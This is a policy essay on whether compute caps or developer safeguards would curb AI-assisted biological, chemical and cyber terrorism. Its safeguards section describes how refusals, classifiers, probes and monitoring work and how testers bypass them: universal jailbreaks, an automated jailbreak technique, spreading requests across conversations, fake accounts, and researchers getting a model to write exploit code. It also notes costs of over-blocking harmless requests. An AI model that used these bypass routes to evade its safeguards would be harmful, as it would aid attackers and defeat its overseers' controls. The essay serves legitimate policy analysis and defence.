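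The radiological attack was probably not the most lethal of the four kinds, because radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and the scenario counted anyone exposed to dangerous radiation as a casualty. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the experts' estimates of what would have happened varied widely. On average, technical specialists gave a model-assisted biological plan a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorist operations gave it nearly 20 per cent.

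### What a trial leaves out

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and identified nine recurring problems. Several affect the laboratory trial. Researchers can study only a few of the routes to a weapon, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Their result may therefore miss help a model could give with those stages, and it also misses obstacles that no model would remove.

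Paid students are a poor substitute for terrorists, too. They have less reason to persist, but they have a safe, fully equipped laboratory and no fear of the police. They may also use AI badly. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model, although a cell's appearance is one of the main signs of its health. An interviewee from an AI company expected that a beginner who got little from a model today might do much better after six months of practice. Policymakers usually want to know what people will be able to do a few years after a model's release, but a trial measures only what participants could do in the weeks it ran.

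The models also keep changing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the middle of the laboratory trial, and participants began to use it. A developer can test a new model with an exam the same day, but a new trial would require another 150 people and another summer in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) concludes from a pilot with ten people that researchers should stop looking for statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. These descriptions would show where beginners get stuck and whether a model gets them past it. They would be less useful to a government deciding whether the danger justifies an expensive treaty, because it needs at least a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

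### What developers say about their newest models

By December 2026 the models in these trials were more than a year old. The main evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel one.

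Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 5. Its Mythos models are more powerful, and only vetted customers have direct access to them. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

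Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution, and Anthropic has not shown that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 5.5. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make one. The verdicts on CB-2 also depend heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that they rest mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic and technical advice in red-teaming. Anthropic is judging its own product, and a higher rating would presumably require more costly safeguards. But it has repeatedly published doubts that a company trying only to reassure people would have left out. Zhang's taxonomy paper reports that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that a clear finding of safety on its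 next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below the company's threshold for CBRN uplift. Both models are about as old as those in the laboratory trial.

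The companies' ratings are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. Gupta and colleagues show that OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with roughly an undergraduate's background, and Google DeepMind's extends to attackers with moderate resources. Only Amazon's requires that the model help people produce and deploy a weapon reliably.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is more relevant to an argument about terrorism than CB-2, because few terrorist groups could invent a new weapon even with an expert adviser. CB-2 mainly concerns well-resourced teams, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* specifically mentions state weapons programmes that powerful models might accelerate.

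### What has stopped terrorists so far

To estimate how often attacks succeed without AI, Gupta and colleagues used a database of incidents involving non-state actors and CBRN weapons. They counted only plots in which someone apparently meant to release a harmful agent.

| Weapon | Plots | Attackers used the agent | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
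| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

No terrorist is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which an AI model can't supply. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of the 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials.

The database begins in 1990, so it leaves out the largest biological attack by a non-state group in American history. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. The database presumably also leaves out plots that police never discovered or disclosed. The zero in the last column doesn't rule out a small risk of mass casualties. Even if each of the 89 biological plots had about a 3 per cent chance of causing them, the count would still be zero about one time in twenty.

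The best-documented attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the end of the world was near. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a lot of money and several trained scientists, and the police largely left it alone for years. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and describe two programmes with very different results.

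The cult's biological programme failed. It tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, and as far as investigators know it made nobody ill. Its members made mistakes at almost every stage, from acquiring a dangerous organism to producing and spreading it. In one case they released a strain used in animal vaccines that was practically harmless to people. The chemical programme produced a working nerve agent, which the cult used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and to injure thousands. But the large factory it built never worked as planned, and it made the agent for the subway attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid. The attack would have killed many more people if the batch had not been impure and the method of release crude.

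A modern model would probably have made the cult more dangerous, most of all in biology, without making success likely. Some of the biological failures were errors of knowledge that an informed adviser might have caught. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of help and found that it was large. Other failures came from lack of practice, accidents and an organisation in which few people could tell the leaders that they were wrong. A model could have given a second opinion, but Asahara's deputies would have had to ask for it and believe it. The chemists needed less help with basic knowledge, and their difficulties with the factory involved equipment, safety and time as well as advice.

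Few groups resemble Aum. The FBI held an army biodefence scientist responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He already had the skills that a model might teach, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. Most terrorists have used guns, vehicles and home-made explosives. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that they favour technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. But that preference may depend on how hard other weapons are to make, and more groups might try to make biological weapons if a model made it cheaper and easier.

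A major AI-assisted attack was still only a forecast in October 2026, when Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They imagine that a biological, chemical or cyber attack has happened and work backwards to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to it. They also give two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions don't estimate how likely an attack is, so they are more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than for estimating H.

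### From a small uplift to a large danger

A modest uplift can matter even when most attempts fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biological attack has five stages and a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The attack then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If an AI model raises the chance to 90 per cent at two stages where the problem is mostly knowledge, the attack succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, more than three times as often. If ten such groups tried over a decade, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from about 0.3 to about 1.

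The effect on H depends almost entirely on how much harm a successful attack would do. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway kills dozens of people at most. A contagious engineered disease might kill millions, in which case raising the chance of success by even one percentage point would add more expected deaths than any terrorist attack on record has caused. The trials can't show how likely such a disaster is, because nobody can ethically test it and it has never happened. They suggest that models from 2025 raised a novice's chances of completing laboratory work only moderately, and the developers' own ratings suggest that newer models give more help. A government could reasonably regard AI-assisted biological terrorism as unlikely in any one year but serious enough to justify considerable expense.

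### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon can be made of software alone, so a model that writes a working attack program has done most of the work of building one. Biological weapons also require laboratory work by hand, so tests on a computer are a better guide to real danger for cyber weapons than for biological ones. Novices need less skill if the model can also run the attack. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

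Results from cyber trials still don't transfer perfectly to real attacks. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that the practice networks might not be realistic enough for the uplift to mean anything. A real attacker has to get into a particular organisation, avoid detection and cause damage that its staff can't quickly undo. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, though they must protect every weak point while the attacker needs only one. Uplift is probably largest for cyber weapons, although the worst outcomes are biological. Cyberattacks can kill people, for example by disabling hospitals, but a single attack is unlikely to kill on the scale of a pandemic.

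## Would a compute cap keep weapons uplift away from terrorists?

Terrorists don't train leading AI models. They could get one only from someone else, as ordinary customers, by downloading published weights, or by theft. A compute cap could therefore stop them only indirectly, by preventing every developer from making a model that would help them. How much danger the cap would remove depends on how closely a model's ability to help with weapons tracks its training compute, and on how long that relationship lasts.

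### What training compute measures

A dangerous model might be able to work out why a cell culture died, or turn a software flaw into a working attack. Nobody can read either skill off a FLOP count. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how closely general capability follows compute. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale and fitted a simple equation:

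C = k × ln F + b

A cap limits training compute, but models can still become more capable through other changes, mainly better methods and data. In the paper's data, these changes added about 0.3 points a year to what a fixed amount of compute could achieve, while the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year in total, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stopped growing, a little over half of the yearly improvement would have continued.

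That share is uncertain because the estimate for fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points. The tests also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic's models did better at programming than their general scores predicted, and two models with the same compute could easily differ in how much virology they know.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier of AI, so compute looks like an even poorer guide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, according to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

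California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the company has proposed 10^25 since June. These laws impose safety duties rather than a ban, but a cap at 10^26 would miss the same models.

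Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks they probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessing about 10^27 for Mythos. If they are right, a cap at 10^26 would have stopped Anthropic from building its most powerful models the way it did in 2026, though it might not have held them back for long.

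### How quickly better methods would erode a cap

Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP today to train a model that can give some dangerous kind of help, and states ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The ban keeps that help out of new models until developers can train a model that gives it using a hundredth of the compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 100 ÷ ln g years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, which gives 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

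Other estimates of g give very different answers. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a slower rate, with the compute needed to match one 2012 image classifier halving every 16 months over seven years. Progress may also be speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a November report by the evaluator METR as showing that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, a sixfold yearly fall would become thirty-six-fold.

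| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 8.9 years | 17.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 36-fold | Sixfold rate at double speed | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The last column shows when someone could easily train a model with the capability on the small clusters that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves uninspected. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how states would have to keep lowering the limit for monitored clusters while such training became possible on clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

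*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), one of the earliest proposals for a cap, warned that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper to build.

The table is more precise than the evidence behind it supports. Ho and colleagues calculated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which separately imply yearly falls of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. Their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. They also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which is probably wrong. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times at 10^20. If many real techniques work like this, a low cap would last longer than the table suggests.

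Slower research would help even more. If efficiency improved at half the sixfold pace, the required compute would fall about 2.4-fold a year, and the cap would hold for 5.1 years instead of 2.6. At a tenth of the pace, it would hold for about 26 years.

A cap alone would probably not slow research much. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* traced 36 improvements in training methods used for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that half could have emerged even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. A limit on each run would also free up chips from companies' largest runs, which they might use for experiments. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, partly because experiments need so much of it.

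### Capabilities that a cap would miss

A cap on new training would not remove whatever uplift terrorists can get from existing models, including the ones that greatly helped novices with biology problems at a computer.

Developers can also make an old model more capable. They usually train a model to predict text first, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. Kaplan points out that a measure taken after the first stage misses what the second adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, predicted text almost equally well after the first stage, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index of general capability, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show the same pattern, with scores of 127, 142.5 and 149.

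The Scher draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to close this gap. That is a thirtieth of the total compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the limit would rule out large reinforcement learning programmes. It is much less clear whether it would rule out a smaller programme aimed at one dangerous skill, because teaching a model a narrow subject takes less training than improving it at everything.

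Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, stronger one, is another way around a cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the smaller model can come close to the larger one's performance without repeating its training. The compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the smaller one's total. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates, so their sixfold figure doesn't include the effect of distillation.

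Distillation can take little compute. Training requires about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is far below the 10^22 at which the draft's monitoring begins. The resulting model might match the stronger one in one subject, though not in everything. Developers below the cap will have stronger models to distill from as long as models above it remain in use.

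A cap on training also does not limit the compute used when a model runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. One that completes a task one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. An attacker can test a program on a practice network in seconds, while a novice with ten suggested laboratory procedures may not know which to trust. Extra compute at the time of use therefore probably weakens a training cap more for cyber weapons than for biological ones.

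Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scaling could weaken their agreement. They say controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures than controlling training, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they need far less compute than a leading chatbot. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not ban models above either threshold. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

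Several biological models have passed the lower figure without coming near the higher one. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per weight and letter, that is roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The first Evo model took only a little over 10^22 FLOP. Researchers have used the Evo models to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

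These models could help with making weapons because some of their medical capabilities can also be misused. They are less useful to a novice than a chatbot is, because the user has to know what to ask for, judge the output and then make it in a laboratory. They would most likely help a team that already includes trained biologists, and few terrorist groups have such a team.

The Scher draft restricts specialised models less than general ones. It would allow exceptions for medical technology and encourage research on particular applications such as drug discovery. This makes sense for an agreement against superintelligence, because protein models don't bring it much closer. Drafters worried mainly about terrorism would probably set the lowest limit for biology instead.

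### Where a cap against today's uplift would have to sit

No developer has published the training compute of the main models in the 2025 uplift trials. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, from a few months earlier, below 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the models that helped novices took 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, and the compute needed to match them falls sixfold a year. A developer could then match them in December 2026, about a year and a half later, with around 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed would stay above the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP for another eight months.

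The cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP at the sixfold rate, or about 10^23 at the threefold rate, to keep the same help out of new models until the end of 2030. The lower figure is not far above what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, and even the higher one is less than it used for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures depend on a guess about the starting point, but a guess ten times higher would move the dates by only 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

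A cap this low would forbid nearly every useful kind of new general model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would be far over the limit, as would Evo 2 and ESM3. States would give up new models for programming, translation, teaching and medicine to exclude a small part of the information these models contain. A FLOP count can't distinguish a model trained on virology from one trained only on contract law. The cap also wouldn't remove the older models that already provide the uplift.

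### The case for delay

A cap makes more sense against help with weapons that no model yet gives. The CB-2 level of help with novel weapons is one example, if Anthropic's assessments of its own models are right. If giving such help takes a model trained with much more compute than anyone has used, a cap near today's level would postpone such a model, and no copies of it would already be in circulation.

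The length of the delay depends on what would have happened without the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the dangerous capability needs 100 times the compute of today's largest run at today's efficiency, and each year compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency sixfold, then effective compute grows 27-fold a year and developers reach the capability in about 1.4 years. With compute frozen, efficiency gains alone would take 2.6 years, so the cap would delay the capability by about 14 months.

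With a threefold efficiency gain, the cap causes a delay of about 2.4 years. If it came with restrictions that halved the pace of research from the sixfold rate, the delay would be about 3.7 years. But if frontier developers can keep improving without larger training runs, as Kaplan suggests, freezing the size of a run delays them less than this calculation implies.

A year's delay could be valuable if governments used it to require more DNA manufacturers to check their customers, improve outbreak detection and prepare to make vaccines faster. Software companies could use existing models to repair flaws. Scher and colleagues expect that AI will be able to attack critical systems before it has helped to secure them all. Delaying the next generation of attackers' tools would give defenders a chance to catch up, but a cap would also deny defenders stronger models. Anthropic applied the same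 reasoning about delay on a much smaller scale in November, when it decided to postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to work on the security of its weights.

Delay is also valuable without new defences. If the stronger model would make attempts to cause a pandemic more likely to succeed, the risk stays lower until that model exists. For example, if the model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent (invented numbers), a 14-month delay would avoid almost half a percentage point of risk. That is a substantial benefit when an attack could kill millions, even though the cap would only postpone the danger.

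A cap might also make supervision easier. Inspectors can watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres more easily than thousands of small laboratories, so while a dangerous capability still requires a very large run, a cap helps them make sure that nobody carries one out unnoticed. But a low cap could increase the number of leading developers, because many more organisations could reach the limit. Many companies and universities could afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, for example, which 16 H100s could complete in two years. A cap would leave fewer developers to supervise only if states also controlled large clusters and approved substantial runs in advance, as the Scher draft requires.

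### Restricting research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues don't expect a fixed compute cap to keep working by itself. They point out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance about sevenfold. If efficiency triples each year, that was nearly two years of progress in one step, and another such step might come with little warning.

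Their restrictions therefore cover research on better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, as well as on better training methods. For runs in the monitored band, the list of approved techniques could restrict distillation as well as new algorithms, because the draft's definition of training methods includes ways of generating data. This check would not apply to smaller runs.

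The agreement's technical director could lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council. If training became six times more efficient every year, the two governments would have to agree to cut the limits by more than four-fifths every year to keep the capabilities achievable under them from rising.

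*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check that such research had stopped. Its 28 possible methods include rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside AI companies, searches of computers and automated code reviews. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The effect on efficiency could be smaller than the cut in effort, because the most determined researchers might continue and AI systems might do much of their work.

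Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and half of the improvements in Barnett's list needed no more than eight. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to prove their methods would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to detect.

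These restrictions would make a cap last longer, but they would require much more of the states that adopted it. Governments would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons, and rival governments would have to convince each other that they had done so. Scher and colleagues accept this burden because they believe the alternative could be human extinction. A government concerned only with terrorism would be asking for the same surveillance to delay one part of the danger.

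## How well can safeguards and access controls stop misuse of closed models?

The case against a cap depends on downstream measures removing most of the danger, which means a high d. These measures are most likely to work on closed models, because the developer can inspect and refuse requests. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own products.

### The layers of protection

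Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. Refusals cost almost nothing to run, but they depend on the model's judgement of what a user wants, and users can lie. In Zhang and colleagues' computer trial, most of the novices with models seemed to get past the safeguards easily. More capable models don't necessarily refuse better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted users' claims of authorisation, which it couldn't check, more readily than Opus 5 did.

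Classifiers are separate AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and block the answer if it looks dangerous. A developer can retrain them without changing the main model. Fable's cyber safeguards have two stages. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers inside the model as it works. It screens every conversation and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most of its services, Anthropic sends a blocked cyber question to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

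Blocked biology questions now go to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker than Fable at biology. But Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, so it needs safeguards too.

An attacker can also spread a project over many innocent-looking conversations. Monitoring is meant to catch this. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days when it launched them in June 2026, so that its staff could look for patterns across requests. Staff can then close an account or alert the authorities. These alerts may reveal plots the authorities would otherwise have missed, whereas a compute cap would produce no such leads.

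Monitoring has since become less complete. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system in which business customers store their own records and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without Anthropic keeping their data. A terrorist is more likely to have a personal account than a corporate one, but an employee could misuse an employer's account.

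Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another. Anthropic reports that people who distil its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but honest users lose some privacy, and companies don't always have checks in place when they need them. In June, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time whether a user was American.

For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer can block everyone except people it has vetted. Anthropic has one programme for cyber defenders and another, developed with the US government, for life scientists. An approved biologist gets a model with looser safeguards for biology and the usual ones for everything else. Vetting can fail when the dangerous person has excellent credentials, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters did.

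All these layers depend on keeping the weights secret. A company can encrypt them, let very few employees handle them, require two people to approve any access, and limit how fast data can leave the building. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters might take up a terabyte. If a thief can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them takes almost 12 days, which gives guards time to notice.

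If, to use invented numbers, refusals stop 80 per cent of attempts, classifiers stop 95 per cent of the rest, and monitoring catches half of what remains, one attempt in 200 succeeds. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the layers as independent, when someone skilled enough to get past the classifiers has probably also learned to evade monitoring.

### How hard the classifiers are to defeat

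A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular request, while a universal one works for most dangerous requests in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter more for weapons, because a novice would need help with many steps.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports the most detailed published test of classifiers against weapons questions. The researchers offered bounties to testers who could find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. AI graders compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk failure if it got answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions.

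| System | Testers' queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version of the same idea | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second row alone is weak evidence, because testers would have found two or fewer failures about one time in five even if the new classifier had been no better than the old system. But the two newer designs together had seven failures, and the old rate would have produced about 15.

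The finished system adds a probe to the two-stage design. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that made it answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But a terrorist might need only some of those answers, or less detail. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

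Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, and it answered 74.2 per cent correctly in normal use. Under two jailbreaks that had worked against the previous generation of classifiers, its accuracy fell to 49 and 32.3 per cent. One jailbreak reduced accuracy much less than the other, so attackers may be able to find methods that do less damage.

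These classifiers need little computation. The previous generation added 23 per cent to the computation needed to answer users. The single classifier needed about one and a half times as much as that, and the finished system needs a fortieth of what the single classifier did, so it would add roughly 1 per cent. The finished system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous generation. Even so, if one exchange in a million came from a would-be attacker, there would be about 500 flags for each such exchange, so staff can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent.

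The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced in December 2025 that its testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. It also reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put the time at about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

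UK AISI's published results on Fable 5 are from June and concern hacking rather than biology. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the institute needed a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could also get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that it had limited time and used newly adapted methods, so these figures don't measure how strong the safeguards are.

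Other testers had less success. In a public bounty programme, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only two narrow ones for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. SC Media also reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again used both its own tests and outside ones. It found no jailbreak in its most severe category and called defeating the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company did not let UK AISI examine Mythos 5.1, the less guarded version of the same model, before release. That excluded one of the most experienced independent testers when its findings would have been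 most useful.

The people who defeat these systems are mostly specialists, and a terrorist who needs a model's help with basic laboratory work probably isn't one. A specialist could sell or publish a method, but the developer of a closed model can block it once it becomes known. The safeguards therefore work much better against novices than against a skilled team that keeps its methods secret.

This affects d, which is a share of harm, not of attempts. Suppose novices make 90 per cent of attempts but account for only half the expected harm, because skilled groups are more likely to succeed. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of novices and half of the skilled groups, they stop about 94 per cent of attempts but remove about 75 per cent of the harm. A company could truthfully report that it stops 94 per cent of attempts when a government needs to know the reduction in harm.

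### The cost in refused questions

The 0.05 per cent figure doesn't apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic chose to block far more. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin that a jailbreak has to get through before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

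The safeguards burden a few professions more heavily than that average suggests. Fable 5 initially passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. The security researcher Matt Suiche complained that even a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

Misuse is hard to block because beneficial and harmful work can look the same. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A classifier that blocks questions about isolating toxins would obstruct similar research, but allowing them might help a poisoner.

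Better classifiers have reduced the burden but not removed it. In August, Anthropic diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model, mostly by letting through medical and educational ones. In September, it made its cyber safeguards intervene about 60 per cent less often for users of its programming tool, partly by letting everyone search source code for flaws. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model unless the user has joined the programme for life scientists.

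These losses to medicine and industry are real, but they are much smaller than the losses from a low compute cap, under which approved scientists would have no stronger model to apply to use.

### Two restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to an earlier Anthropic statement quoted in City AM's *‘Safe’ version of Anthropic’s Mythos model hits market*.

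Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group that included Amazon and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. By June about 200 organisations had access. Anthropic used those two months to build safeguards, and on 9 June it released the next version in two forms. It released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to the existing partners.

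Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign, it suspended both models for everybody.

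The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow failures would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

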